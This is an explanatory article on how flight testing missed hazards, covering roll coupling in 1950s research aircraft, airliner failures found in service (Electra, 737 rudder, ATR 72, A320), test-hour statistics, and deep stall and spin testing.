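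Day also gives a reason why some rolls were worse than others. When an aircraft rolls 90 degrees about its own length, an angle of attack of 5 degrees becomes a sideslip of 5 degrees, which the coupling then amplifies. In the simulator, rolls begun at a higher angle of attack produced larger swings. When the aircraft's main axis of inertia pointed straight into the airflow, the swings almost disappeared. Pulling out of a dive while rolling requires a high angle of attack, and Day thinks this explains why such manoeuvres were so violent early in the F-100A programme. The spinning engine also made the swings about 30% larger in left rolls than in right ones.

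A larger fin fixed the problem. North American first said it would need 90 days to deliver one, but under pressure did so in nine. The largest version had 27.5% more area than the original and was taller in proportion. It roughly doubled directional stability, because the fuselage had been cancelling much of the old fin's stabilizing effect. Day gives a calculated critical roll rate of 1.6 radians per second for the original fin at Mach 0.7. By the yaw formula, doubling Nβ raises that by 41%, to about 2.3. He reports little or no further trouble after the larger fin entered service.

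When Walker tested the YF-102, a delta-winged fighter, in 1955, he approached roll coupling in steps. He stopped the first several rolls at about 10 degrees of sideslip, and the aircraft recovered each time. In a later roll at 39,500 feet, the sideslip kept growing after he reversed the ailerons and reached 30 degrees. But the dynamic pressure at that height was too low to overload the aircraft, and it recovered when he centred the controls.

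### The X-2, September 1956

By the time of the X-2's fastest flights, engineers could work out the danger beforehand. The Air Force had bought an analogue computer, which solved the equations of motion fast enough for a pilot to fly a simulated aircraft, and Day and his colleagues used it to build a simulator of the X-2. After each flight they entered the latest measurements, estimated how much stability the aircraft would lose at the next increase in speed, and let the pilot try that speed in the simulator. Day regards this 1954 machine as the first simulator that engineers used for all three tasks of planning flights, training pilots and analysing data.

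The simulator also showed that using the X-2's ailerons to stop a roll at supersonic speed made the roll worse. The aircraft flew at these speeds with its rudder locked, so the ailerons had to control both roll and yaw. Using them to stop a roll also yawed the nose the wrong way, and the resulting sideslip rolled the aircraft more strongly than the ailerons could resist. A fast enough roll would set off inertia coupling.

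Day and Reisert (1959), in *Flight Behavior of the X-2 Research Airplane*, give the forecast for Mach 2.7 to 3.2. Even with the most pessimistic estimates, the X-2 would be stable at an angle of attack of about 2 degrees, but above 4 degrees it would diverge. Engineers told the pilots to keep the angle low until they had slowed to Mach 2.4, and only then to turn for home.

That limit came from the highest speed at which anyone had measured stability. Pilots measured it by moving the controls sharply and recording how the aircraft responded, but they did not do this above Mach 2.4, so the values for higher speeds were extrapolations. On 23 July 1956 Colonel Pete Everest flew to Mach 2.87, slowed to Mach 2.2 before turning, and landed safely. His flight showed that the aircraft could go that fast in nearly straight flight, but the engineers still had no stability measurements above Mach 2.4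 to compare with the forecast.

The Air Force had agreed to hand the X-2 to NACA by 1 October and wanted to reach its design speed of Mach 3 first. Captain Milburn Apt flew it on 27 September. He had not flown a rocket aircraft before, but he had practised on the simulator and flown many roll-coupling tests in the F-100A. He followed the planned path so well, and the engine burned for so much longer than expected, that the aircraft reached Mach 3.20. The planned step of Mach 0.13 had become Mach 0.33, and the aircraft was Mach 0.8 beyond its last stability measurement.

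Apt was also farther from the dry lake where he had to land, and slowing to Mach 2.4 before turning would have taken him farther still. He turned straight away, and the angle of attack rose to about 5 degrees. For about seven seconds he held the ailerons to the right while the aircraft kept rolling left. When the roll rate passed 1.35 radians per second, the calculated critical value, the aircraft swung violently about all three axes and went into a spin. Apt separated the nose capsule at about 40,000 feet but could not escape from it, and he died when it hit the ground.

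Day suggests that Apt may have distrusted the simulator, as most pilots did at the time, or feared that he would not reach the lake. The second explanation points to a fault in the plan. The rule about slowing down first was correct, but the plan relied on the engine stopping on time so that Apt would have enough room to follow it.

Day had a stake in this account because he was NACA's project engineer for the X-2 and served on the accident board. His strongest evidence is that the forecast came before the flight. He writes that when the recording film came back from the laboratory, its traces looked just like those from the simulator, including Apt's training runs. The later numerical match is weaker evidence, because he and Reisert had to adjust two of the wind-tunnel values slightly to reproduce the motion. By those values, the aircraft was also beyond its stability limit above Mach 3.1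 even at a low angle of attack, yet it did not diverge until about 20 seconds later.

### Whether anyone had foreseen it

Phillips had published the explanation of roll coupling more than six years before the incidents of October 1954, contrary to the common account that it took everyone by surprise. Air & Space Forces Magazine, for example, writes that the X-3 "inadvertently" provided an understanding of it. The X-3 provided some of the first good measurements on a full-sized aircraft. After the incidents, NACA sent two engineers from its flight station in California to Langley to consult Phillips. Its first report on the X-3 and F-100A, in February 1955, cited only his paper.

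His 1948 warning was fairly specific. He described dangerous attitude changes in rapid rolls at high altitude for aircraft with short wings, high density and most of their weight in the fuselage, a description that closely fits the X-3. In the NASA memoir he also recalls predicting trouble for fighters then being designed, but the 1948 paper does not mention fighters. It described a type of aircraft, and designers had to check whether their own were of that type. Day writes that people had thought of the paper as only "an intellectual exercise".

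There were practical reasons for that. University courses treated pitch separately from roll and yaw, and Phillips had to simplify the combined equations to solve them by hand. Builders had also had little reason to worry about the effect before. Reaves, a Lockheed test pilot, wrote in *Inertial Coupling* that earlier fighters could roll quickly enough but were too slow to reach the conditions where coupling could develop.

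Engineers also made an error when they compared flight with prediction. They usually estimated directional stability from how fast the aircraft swung from side to side after a disturbance, and their results rarely agreed with the wind tunnel. In the mid-1950s several engineers realised that the usual formula left out a term that grows with angle of attack and with the ratio of Iz to Ix. That ratio was 5.9 for the F-100A and 15.9 for the X-3. Until they added the term, a difference between flight and prediction could come from either the formula or the aircraft. Weil (1961), one of the two engineers NACA had sent to Langley, warned that flight data can be dangerously misleading without careful interpretation.

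So the claim of surprise is partly right for the X-1A, X-3 and F-100A. The theory existed, but there is little sign that anyone used it to set a safe roll rate for those aircraft before they flew. The claim is wrong for the X-2, because engineers had worked out the danger for that aircraft at those speeds and the pilot had flown it in the simulator.

### After the X-2

With NACA's next rocket aircraft, the X-15, the team had time to act on a forecast. While planning re-entries from about 200,000 feet and above, Day found that the simulated aircraft became uncontrollable if the automatic dampers failed. He traced the problem to the lower fin, which designers had added for stability during the climb. Before trying a high flight without the fin, the team flew without it to only Mach 4.3, on 4 October 1961, and checked that the measurements agreed with the forecast. They gathered wind-tunnel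 data for another 11 months and then left the fin off for all of the remaining 130 flights.

The Space Shuttle could not go through such steps, because its first return from orbit had to cover the whole range from hypersonic speed to landing. Its engineers therefore ran many simulations with the aircraft's predicted stability deliberately made worse. They also found that it had the same reversed response to the ailerons as the X-2, and used small rockets to control yaw. On the first three orbital flights, the measurements agreed well with predictions for three of the four main stability and control quantities, but the fourth differed at some hypersonic speeds.

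## From 1959: hazards that certification flying missed and airline service found

The research aircraft of the 1950s got into trouble at speeds, heights or roll rates that nobody had flown before. Four types of airliner met serious hazards after their test programmes had ended, well inside the limits that airline pilots must observe. Test crews had already flown beyond those limits, which should have made airline flights safer.

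### The Lockheed Electra, 1959 and 1960

US regulators certified the Electra, an airliner with four turboprops (jet engines that turn propellers), in August 1958. On 29 September 1959, a Braniff Airways Electra lost its left wing over Texas, killing all 34 people aboard. The airline had received the aircraft 11 days earlier, according to Plane & Pilot's *Fixing Flutter Is Nothing New*. The flight engineer's last log entry recorded 275 knots at 15,000 feet and normal engine readings, according to the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Braniff Airways, Inc., Lockheed Electra, N 9705C, Buffalo, Texas* (1961).

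On 17 March 1960, a Northwest Airlines Electra lost its right wing over Indiana, killing all 63 aboard, and investigators could not at first explain why. The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Northwest Airlines Lockheed Electra, N 121US, Near Cannelton, Indiana* (1961) gives its speed as about 260 knots. The design dive speed was 405 knots, so the dynamic pressure was only about 41% of its value at that speed. Lockheed's flutter tests and analyses had all shown the aircraft free of flutter at and above normal operating speeds. Vibrations in the wing also died away quickly, so investigators looked for something outside the wing that could drive it.

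The hazard was in the propellers, which could wobble in a circle opposite to their direction of spin. Engineers call this motion whirl mode. A spinning propeller acts as a gyroscope, so it tips at right angles to any push. If a gust tips the propeller up, the engine mount pushes it back down, and the propeller swings left. The mount resists that too, so the propeller dips, swings right and comes up again.

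On an undamaged Electra, the propeller whirled at about five cycles a second, and the motion soon died out. The wing twisted at about 3.5 cycles a second and bent at about two. A weakened mount let the propeller whirl more widely and more slowly. When the whirl slowed to about three cycles a second, it drove the wing, and the wing's motion kept the propeller whirling. Tests showed that this could become catastrophic within 20 to 40 seconds.

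An undamaged engine installation had a stiffness of 15.9 million inch-pounds per radian. At that stiffness, whirl mode could not drive the wing at any speed below 486 knots, which is 120% of the design dive speed. Below about 8 million, half the undamaged value, whirl mode could drive the wing at cruising speed.

In the wreckage, saw-toothed fractures in the right wing showed that the load had reversed repeatedly, and curved scratches in an outboard engine showed that it had swung violently before it broke away. At NASA's Langley centre, engineers softened the outboard engine mounts on a one-eighth-scale model and found that the whirling propellers set the wing oscillating.

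The cause of the damage to the real mounts is less certain, but the FAA's *Lockheed L-188 Electra* attributes it to hard landings. Pilots who were used to piston-engined aircraft cut the power well above the runway. On the Electra this increased the drag of the large propellers and took away the fast air they blew over the wing, so the aircraft dropped. A broken upper mount did not make the engine droop, so a crew walking round the aircraft would not see the break.

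The Civil Aeronautics Board was more cautious. It thought severe damage to a nacelle, the housing around an engine, would probably have shown up in the wreckage. It thought the wing, or the wing and outboard nacelles, most probably already had damage that nobody could recognise, but it said the starting sequence was "not established". The FAA's summary contains no new physical evidence to settle the matter.

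Lockheed also had earlier signs that the wing twisted more than its engineers expected. During a company test dive through turbulence on 31 October 1959, about a month after the first crash, rivets lost their heads, the wing buckled slightly and fuel leaked out. Engineers had measured propeller stresses only on the inboard engines, because experience suggested those were the critical ones. When they later measured an outboard propeller, its stresses exceeded acceptable levels because the wing twisted downward as speed rose. Lockheed reinforced the wing after the dive and tilted the nacelles up three degrees to reduce the propeller stresses. After the second crash, a full re-evaluation found that turbulence moved the outboard nacelles differently than the designers had assumed, which twisted the wing harder.

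The FAA cut the maximum cruising speed from 324 to 275 knots three days after the second crash. Both accidents had happened near 275 knots, so five days later the FAA cut the limit to 225. Lockheed then redesigned the mounts and nacelles and strengthened the wing. In 1964 US regulators began requiring manufacturers to consider flutter with parts of the structure, including engine mounts, already broken. The FAA reports no Electra accidents from whirl mode since the redesign.

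### The Boeing 737 rudder, 1991 and 1994

On 3 March 1991 a United Airlines 737 crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people aboard. On 8 September 1994 USAir flight 427 was approaching Pittsburgh when it flew through the wake of a Boeing 727, rolled left and hit the ground 28 seconds later, killing 132 people.

On the 737, one main hydraulic unit moved the rudder, the hinged surface on the tail fin that turns the nose left or right. Two hydraulic systems fed that unit through a valve containing two sliding cylinders, one inside the other. If one cylinder jammed, the other was supposed to counteract it.

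The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which had taken over US accident investigation, concluded that the outer slide had most likely jammed away from its neutral position. The inner slide then travelled too far and sent fluid to the wrong side of the piston. The rudder swung fully left while the pilot pressed the right pedal, and further pressure on that pedal held it there. The FAA's *Boeing Model 737-3B7* explains why the crew could not correct the roll. At 190 knots, with the flaps at their first setting, full ailerons and spoilers almost exactly balanced full rudder, and a few knots slower they could no longer counter it.

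An ordinary test of the valve would not have revealed this. According to the NTSB's accident report, the accident valve passed its maker's acceptance test several times. Investigators also shook the unit, put nitrogen in the fluid, let dirt settle in the valve and jammed metal chips into its ports. None of these tests reproduced the accident.

In August and October 1996, investigators cooled a new rudder control unit and the one from flight 427 to about −40 °F, then injected hydraulic fluid at 170 °F. The new unit worked normally, but the one from flight 427 stuck briefly, once for about five seconds. None of the observers noticed a reversal. Boeing engineers later studied the recorded data and built a test unit with the outer slide jammed in chosen positions. When the slide was jammed more than halfway from neutral and the pilot's command was strong enough, the internal linkage flexed and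 the rudder moved the wrong way.

Boeing and the FAA still doubted that this had happened in flight. In a flight test, the temperatures of the valve housing and the incoming fluid differed by at most 13 °F, while the smallest difference that had jammed Boeing's tightest valve was 145 °F. The FAA accepted that nobody could disprove the NTSB's explanation, but found no conclusive evidence for it. Boeing also pointed out that the accident valve had no marks. This is evidence against a jam caused by a metal chip, but not against a thermal jam, because the thermal jams in the laboratory left no marks either. The tests therefore prove that a single jam can reverse the rudder, but not what caused the jam on flight 427.

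The NTSB had already written in 1992 that analysis by Boeing and Parker Hannifin, the valve's maker, had found a potential for reversal in all the main rudder units on 737s, through a different jam. Earlier tests had suggested that a pilot would lose control of the rudder only if both slides jammed, the NTSB explained in 1997, and a double jam would be much rarer than a single one.

The NTSB asked for a "reliably redundant" rudder system, and the FAA had 22 experts spend a year studying how the rudder could fail. Lopez and Norris reported in FlightGlobal that the FAA had already ordered airlines to fit a redesigned hydraulic unit, but that the new unit still used the two-slide valve. After the study, the FAA planned a new rudder system, though it still held that the rudder could jam only under "extremely improbable conditions".

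### The ATR 72 at Roselawn, 1994

On 31 October 1994, American Eagle flight 4184, an ATR 72 twin-engined turboprop, was circling over Roselawn, Indiana, waiting to land at Chicago. Although no part had broken, the aircraft rolled over after about half an hour in freezing drizzle and crashed, killing all 68 people aboard.

At the time, certification rules covered clouds with droplets up to about 50 micrometres across. Drops in freezing drizzle can be ten times wider, and so a thousand times heavier. Small droplets mostly follow the air round the wing, and the few that hit it land near the front, where rubber boots inflate to crack off the ice. Heavy drops cross the airflow, hit farther back and freeze behind the boots.

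On the ATR 72 this left a ridge of ice ahead of the ailerons. Pilots moved the ailerons through cables, without hydraulic power, so air pressure on the ailerons acted directly on the controls. The crew had been circling with the flaps partly extended. When they retracted the flaps, the wing needed a higher angle of attack to produce the same lift, and the flow separated behind the ridge. Low pressure then pulled the right aileron up, the autopilot disconnected and the aircraft rolled right.

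ATR had tested the aircraft in natural icing and with artificial ice on the wing, but only for the droplet sizes covered by the certification rules. After the crash, a US Air Force tanker sprayed an ATR 72 with dyed water to imitate drizzle, and a ridge of ice formed behind the de-icing boots. The NTSB criticised ATR for not fully telling airlines what it had learned from earlier incidents in freezing rain and drizzle. French investigators put more weight than the NTSB did on the crew's actions.

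The FAA banned the type from known icing conditions in December 1994, and ATR then fitted wider boots. The FAA did not add larger drops to its certification rules for new airliners until 2014.

### The Airbus A320 flight computer, 2025

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched nose-down without a command from its pilots. The crew diverted to Tampa, where at least 15 people went to hospital. Airbus suspected the ELAC, a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons.

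A computer stores data as electrical charge, and a high-energy particle passing through a chip can change a stored value. On 28 November Airbus announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data needed by the flight controls. The problem affected software version L104. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) described the computer's malfunction only as a possible contributing factor, and such particles usually leave no lasting damage that would confirm radiation as the cause.

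EASA ordered airlines to replace the software before the next flight, apart from a few flights to reach a maintenance base. About 6,000 aircraft could have been affected. Mechanics could reload the previous version on most of them, but some older aircraft needed different computers. By 1 December Airbus reported that fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting.

The A320 had been in service since 1988, but experience with an earlier software version applies to a later one only where the two behave alike. A bench test can check that the new version gives the right commands, but to find this fault it would also have to corrupt the right piece of data at the right time.

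### What a clean test programme can prove

Suppose a hazard strikes at a constant rate of λ times per flight hour. The probability that N hours pass without it is e^(−λN). For a 95% upper bound, find the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λN) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / N ≈ 3/N

If a hazard does not appear in 3,000 test hours, we can be 95% confident that it occurs less than about once in 1,000 hours. A hazard that occurs once in 100,000 hours has about a 3% chance of appearing in those tests, but a fleet of 200 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would meet it about six times a year.

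The requirement for catastrophic failures is far stricter. They must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance quoted in the NTSB's accident report defines as about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. Regulators derived this figure from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours. They attributed about a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, or one per ten million flight hours, and assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures. Dividing the rate by 100 gives one in a billion for each failure.

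Supporting that rate by flight testing alone would take three billion flight hours without an event, or more than 3,400 years for a hundred test aircraft flying day and night.

Even the weak bound of 3/N holds only if the test hours resemble service. Three thousand hours with sound engine mounts provide no bound on what happens with broken ones, and hours in ordinary icing clouds provide none for freezing drizzle. Engineers also have evidence from older aircraft that share parts and principles with the new one and have flown millions of hours, but they need an argument beyond the flight tests to decide how far that evidence applies to the new one.

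### Safety assessment and redundancy

Manufacturers make that argument in a system safety assessment, an analysis they submit for certification that covers how a system can fail, how often and with what effect. Engineers list what the system does and ask what would happen if each function stopped or worked wrongly. The worse the effect, the lower the failure rate they must show. They then work out which combinations of faults could cause each effect and estimate how often each fault occurs from service records and laboratory tests.

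Redundancy makes very low failure rates possible. If two channels fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Engineers can test each channel for a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours and multiply the two rates, without testing for ten billion hours.

But the result depends heavily on the two channels failing independently. If 1% of failures disable both channels together, the combined rate is about one in ten million per hour, 100 times the limit. Two computers running the same software can make the same mistake, so a second copy offers little protection against a design error. For software errors, regulators require disciplined development, review and testing instead of an estimated failure rate, with more checks where an error could be more dangerous.

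Multiplying the hourly failure rates also understates the risk when a fault can stay hidden. If mechanics check the backup channel only every 1,000 hours, and it has the same failure rate of one in 100,000 per hour, there is on average a 0.5% chance that it has already failed when the main channel does. The combined rate rises to one in 20 million per hour, 50 times the limit. Hidden faults of this kind include a broken engine mount that does not make the engine droop and a valve jam that clears before anyone examines it.

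An assessment also misses any failure its authors didn't list, and it goes out of date if the design changes, as happened on the 737 MAX. One defence is to assume a failure, however unlikely it seems, and show that the aircraft survives it. The 1964 flutter rule requires this for broken structure. After flight 427, the FAA's reviewers examined the 737's flight controls regardless of how probable each failure was, and made 27 recommendations. The NTSB later asked the FAA to require that an airliner could keep flying with a control jammed at any possible position.

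### Reports from service

Airlines and manufacturers must report certain failures to regulators. If a problem is likely to exist on other aircraft of the same type, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, modify or restrict them. This process can draw on far more flight hours than any test programme, but those flights carry passengers.

How soon a hazard found in airline service is corrected depends on whether anyone understands the early events. The FAA restricted the Electra three days after its second crash, but nearly six months after its first. ATR aircraft had incidents in freezing precipitation years before the Roselawn crash. Regulators acted on the A320 within 30 days of one non-fatal event. It helped that a recorder had preserved the aircraft's movements and that Airbus could identify the software version.

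In a 2006 review of how regulators certify safety-critical systems, the NTSB concluded that risk assessment has to continue throughout an aircraft's life, using operating data and service history. That would mean checking, after any unexpected event, which assumptions in the original assessment the event contradicts. The Electra had such an event more than four months before its second crash, when the test dive twisted the wing hard enough to damage it.

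## From 1963: deep stall, spin and departure testing

Test crews had not looked for the hazards that airline service exposed, but they do look for stalls. Certification requires many deliberate stalls, and pilots approach each one gradually, losing a little speed at a time and recovering when the nose drops. In the 1960s, some new jets recovered normally from several stalls in a row and then could not recover from the next.

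Below the stall, lift and pitching moment (the turning effect that raises or lowers the nose) change roughly in proportion to the angle of attack, so engineers can predict the next measurement fairly well from the last few. Beyond the stall, the forces become nonlinear, and one more degree can change them sharply or reverse their direction. The aircraft may also have several steady states for the same control positions. If it jumps from one to another, returning the controls to where they were may not bring it back, a property called hysteresis.

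### How an aircraft gets stuck in a stall

Many jets of the 1960s had engines on the rear fuselage and a T-tail, with the horizontal tail mounted on top of the fin. The wing's wake passes below such a tail in normal flight, but at a high enough angle of attack it covers the tail, and the elevators lose most of their effect. According to Kitplanes' *Build, Test, Refine and Fix*, a stalled wing can also lose more lift behind the centre of gravity than ahead of it, which pushes the nose up.

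In steady flight the pitching moment is zero, and the aircraft is stable if a small increase in angle of attack produces a nose-down moment. Nguyen, Lowenberg and Neild (2021), in *A Frequency-Domain Approach to Analysing Dynamic Deep Stall Recovery*, plot a typical curve of pitching moment against angle of attack for a T-tail aircraft. The curve crosses zero three times, and the third crossing, at 51 degrees, is stable. An aircraft that settles there falls steeply with its nose near the horizon, which pilots call a deep stall.

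An invented aircraft shows how this defeats small steps. Let its pitching moment, in arbitrary units, be

M = 100(x − x³), where x = (α − 25)/20

and α is the angle of attack in degrees. The moment is zero at 5, 25 and 45 degrees. The states at 5 and 45 are stable, and the one at 25 is a tipping point: below it the nose falls back towards 5, above it the nose rises towards 45. The pilot pulls back in steps, and the elevator adds a nose-up moment each time.

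| Nose-up moment from the elevator | Steady angle of attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0° |
| 10 | 6.1° |
| 20 | 7.4° |
| 30 | 9.3° |
| 40 | 48.2° |

At 38.5 units the lower steady state disappears, and the aircraft pitches up to the only one left. A team that extrapolated from the first four results would instead expect an angle of attack of about 12 degrees at the fifth. If the pilot then centres the stick, the aircraft settles at 45 degrees instead of 5. Recovery takes 38.5 units nose-down. Suppose the elevator could supply 50 units in clean air but only 20 in the wing's wake. Even with the stick fully forward, the aircraft would stay at about 43 degrees.

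It could also get there sooner. At 30 units the tipping point has dropped to 18 degrees, only 9 degrees above the steady angle, compared with a gap of 20 degrees when the stick was centred. A gust or a brisk entry can carry the nose across the smaller gap. The steady measurement of 9.3 degrees matches the prediction exactly but does not show how small the gap has become.

### The One-Eleven, October 1963

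The British Aircraft Corporation's One-Eleven, a short-haul airliner, had this layout. On 22 October 1963 the first prototype left Wisley on its 53rd test flight with three pilots and four engineers aboard. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, they planned to stall the aircraft in every configuration, with its centre of gravity as far aft as the team had cleared. An aft centre of gravity shortens the tail's lever arm and makes a deep stall more likely.

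After four stalls with the flaps up, the crew lowered the flaps and began a fifth between 15,000 and 16,000 feet. The approach to the stall seems to have been normal. When the pilot pushed to recover, the elevators responded at first, then floated fully up despite a large push force. The aircraft fell almost level at about 180 feet per second, which left the crew less than a minute and a half. At one point they applied full power, and the nose pitched up a long way. It dropped when they took the power off, then settled level again. All seven crew members died in the crash.

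A stalling wing loses lift, so the aircraft starts to sink, and sinking increases the angle of attack further. The investigators concluded that the nose-down moment just beyond the stall was too weak to pitch the aircraft down fast enough to counteract this. The angle of attack then became too high for the elevators to work.

According to *Flying*, testers of the Gloster Javelin, a British delta-winged fighter, had encountered deep stall at least ten years earlier, although nobody understood much about its causes. NASA then began wind-tunnel studies of T-tails. In *Deep-Stall Aerodynamic Characteristics of T-Tail Aircraft*, Taylor and Ray (1965) found that a larger tail, different engine positions and less lift from the forward fuselage all helped, but Taylor and Ray could not yet offer general design rules.

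The builders of the One-Eleven did not wait for such rules. *One-Eleven crashes*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, lists their changes. They fitted fully powered elevators in place of the original ones, which the airflow moved when the pilot deflected small tabs. They also reshaped the wing's leading edge and added a stick pusher, a device that automatically moves the control column forward before the wing stalls. In August 1964 a test pilot in another One-Eleven wrongly believed he was in a stable stall, and the aircraft came down near Tilshead with substantial damage. Aviation Safety Network records that its centre of gravity was at the furthest forward position, where a deep stall is least likely. The four people aboard survived.

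### The Challenger, April 1980

The Canadair Challenger, a business jet, also had a T-tail, and by 1980 its makers knew the danger. They had fitted the first prototype with a recovery parachute on the tail and given the crew helmets and parachutes, but the aircraft crashed in the Mojave Desert on 3 April.

Bill Scott, the flight test engineer aboard, recounts the flight in *The Day a Challenger Prototype Fell from the Sky* (Scott, 2026). The crew had heard loud banging during stalls the day before and gone home. Mechanics took much of the aircraft apart and found nothing obvious. On the 3rd the crew finished the planned tests, then climbed to repeat the stall in which the banging had occurred. They meant to hold the angle of attack steady while Scott looked for loose items.

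As the pilot, Norm Ronaasen, slowly pulled back, the co-pilot read out the angle of attack as 14 degrees, then 17, then 17 again, then 30 and more than 34. The vane that measured the angle had stuck, which Scott blames on a missing seal that let in desert sand. The true angle kept rising while the reading stayed at 17 degrees, so a manoeuvre that looked like a small, steady step was a large one.

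The parachute brought the nose down, but neither the hydraulic release nor the explosive bolts would detach it, and the aircraft could not fly with it attached. Scott and the co-pilot baled out and survived. Ronaasen died because he baled out too low or his own parachute was faulty. Aviation Safety Network's accident record matches Scott's account on the main points: an unscheduled stall, a binding angle-of-attack indicator and deteriorated hydraulic seals. The cause of the explosive bolts' failure is less certain, because they fired in laboratory tests. Scott suspects a switch was at fault.

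The banging came from the right engine, whose compressor stalled at high angles of attack and shook the engine against its mounting. *The First of a Breed*, an account on the aviation history site Check-Six, reports that this fault had occurred 11 times in seven months, and that an engineer later found the explanation in data the team had recorded before the crash but had not analysed before flying again. Scott describes a single overloaded propulsion engineer and managers who treated hours flown as progress.

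For the remaining stalls, Canadair used a second aircraft with a redundant parachute system and telemetry, so an engineer on the ground could tell the pilot to push the control column forward. An engineer who saw the angle of attack stop changing while the elevator kept moving would have had a reason to stop the test.

Test crews are still tempted to fly manoeuvres outside the plan. In the Flight Test Safety Committee's *Tutorial Flight Test Crew Resource Management Part 2*, a test pilot describes finishing every required stall on a CJ4 business jet with a contaminated leading edge. He then asked to do one more, and it turned the aircraft upside down.

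### Making spin tests incremental

In a spin, a stalled aircraft rotates about a roughly vertical axis as it falls. A spin is one possible result of a departure, or loss of controlled flight. Pilots cannot enter a spin in small steps and compare each step with prediction, and one aircraft may have several kinds of spin.

The same outward swing of nose and tail that causes inertia roll coupling explains why. Rotation tries to flatten the fuselage towards the horizontal, and the air pushes the nose back down. With the wings level and no sideslip, the two balance when

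nose-down aerodynamic moment = (Iz − Ix) Ω² sin α cos α

where Ω is the rotation rate in radians per second and the other symbols are those of the roll-coupling formulas. Take the earlier invented fighter, for which Iz − Ix is 80,000 kg·m². If the air produces 100,000 newton-metres at 50 degrees, the aircraft turns once every 3.9 seconds. If it produces 120,000 at 80 degrees, it turns once every 2.1 seconds. The roll and yaw moments must balance as well, and they decide which of these spins can last. The flat, fast one is usually harder to stop, because the wake of the wing and fuselage covers more of the tail.

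Engineers first find these states with models. In a spin tunnel, such as the 20-foot one at NASA's Langley centre, air blows upwards as fast as the model falls, so the model stays in view as it spins. A technician throws it in already spinning. Engineers then move its controls by remote signal and count the turns it takes to recover. They use the same tests to choose the size of the recovery parachute.

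The model must have the right weight as well as the right shape. At one twenty-fifth scale, it flies at a fifth of the aircraft's speed and completes a turn in a fifth of the time. A 15,000 kg fighter becomes a model of just under 1 kg, or about 2.6 kg to represent flight at 30,000 feet, where the air has about 37% of its sea-level density. The model can still spin differently from the aircraft, because air flowing slowly round a small body separates in different places. The difference can be large if the nose is rounded.

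The technician starts the spin by hand, so tunnel tests don't show whether a pilot could get into it. To find out, engineers drop larger models from helicopters or other aircraft and fly them by radio, trying to make them depart. In the 1970s NASA dropped a three-eighths-scale model of the F-15 fighter from a B-52 bomber, and a pilot on the ground flew it. Engineers also use measurements from models in simulators, where pilots practise recoveries.

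With the full-sized aircraft, testers increase the misuse of the controls. A US military specification has four phases:

- Phase A: the pilot stalls the aircraft and recovers at once.
- Phase B: the pilot briefly applies the wrong controls at the stall, as a startled pilot might.
- Phase C: the pilot holds the wrong controls for several seconds.
- Phase D: the pilot holds them for longer and tries to produce a spin or deep stall.

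An aircraft that departs in phase A counts as extremely susceptible, and one that departs only in phase D as extremely resistant. Within each phase, testers usually start high, with a forward centre of gravity and gentle entries, then move the centre of gravity aft and make the entries more abrupt. They also agree on the heights at which the pilot must stop trying to recover with the controls, deploy the parachute or leave the aircraft.

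This sequence assumes that an aircraft that resists a brief error is safer to test with a longer one. That is reasonable, but a pilot who holds the controls for three seconds instead of one may push the aircraft past a tipping point that the shorter input never approached. Testers have to rely on the models and the parachute in that case.

### When the recovery parachute fails

A tail parachute pulls the tail back and the nose down, and slows the rotation. The Challenger's parachute would not detach. Thirteen years later, Canadair lost a prototype of its Regional Jet, whose parachute came off too easily.

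On 26 July 1993 the crew was testing a new take-off flap setting in a steady, low-speed sideslip at 12,000 feet near Byers, Kansas, according to NTSB (1994). The flight combined the flap setting with a new leading-edge fairing, a lower reference speed and trial settings for the stall warning, according to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives. Engineers had told the crew that 15 degrees of sideslip or the first stall warning would give enough data, and the crew had agreed to stop at the warning. The captain continued to 21 degrees. The aircraft rolled over and entered a deep stall. Some switches for the parachute were in the wrong position, so it separated from the aircraft when the co-pilot deployed it. All three people aboard died.

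Combining the changes saved flights, but it made earlier tests weaker evidence about this test, so the agreed stopping point mattered more than usual.

The spin-recovery parachute on a GA10, a light utility aircraft, failed to open during a spin near Mojave. NTSB (2021) found that half of a connector hook had opened and released the lanyard that should have triggered the parachute. The two pilots pulled the lever repeatedly, then bailed out at 8,500 feet, 500 feet above the minimum they had agreed beforehand. These accidents do not give a failure rate, because a parachute that works rarely leads to an accident report.

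### The F-16: what models predicted and flight showed

The F-16 fighter has little natural stability in pitch and depends on a computer to fly. General Dynamics, its maker, took models into wind tunnels more than 200 times to shape the wing's leading edge, according to the Flight Test Safety Committee's *The Safety Value of Protected Flight Controls* (2022). The engineers then set an angle-of-attack limiter, which keeps the computer from exceeding a set angle even if the pilot commands more.

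NASA's model tests and piloted simulations indicated that an F-16 pilot could still get past the limiter, for example by rolling at low speed in a steep climb, and become stuck in a deep stall. Other wind-tunnel data for the aircraft did not show this. In flight tests, an F-16 did become stuck, and the pilot needed the recovery parachute.

The simulations also suggested a way out. An aircraft in a deep stall rocks slightly as it settles, and a pilot who moves the stick in time with the rocking can build it up until the nose drops far enough for the aircraft to recover. The F-16 has a switch that lifts the computer's limits on the tail so that pilots can do this. Nguyen and colleagues note that in NASA's work some recoveries were slow or failed because pilots could not match the frequency of the rocking. If the pilot reacts late, the rocking may already have died away.

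### Finding the steady states by calculation

Testers would like to know all of an aircraft's steady states before flying near any of them, and bifurcation analysis is a way to map them. The engineer starts with the equations of motion and one known steady state, such as level flight with the elevator centred. The computer changes the elevator angle slightly, solves for the nearby steady state, and repeats, tracing a curve of angle of attack against elevator angle.

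At each point the computer also calculates whether a small disturbance would grow or die away, which separates stable states from unstable ones. In the invented example, the curve bends back on itself at 38.5 units. A program that could only increase the elevator angle would lose the curve there, so the computer steps along the curve instead, round the bend and up to the deep stall. The resulting S-shaped diagram shows every tipping point on that curve.

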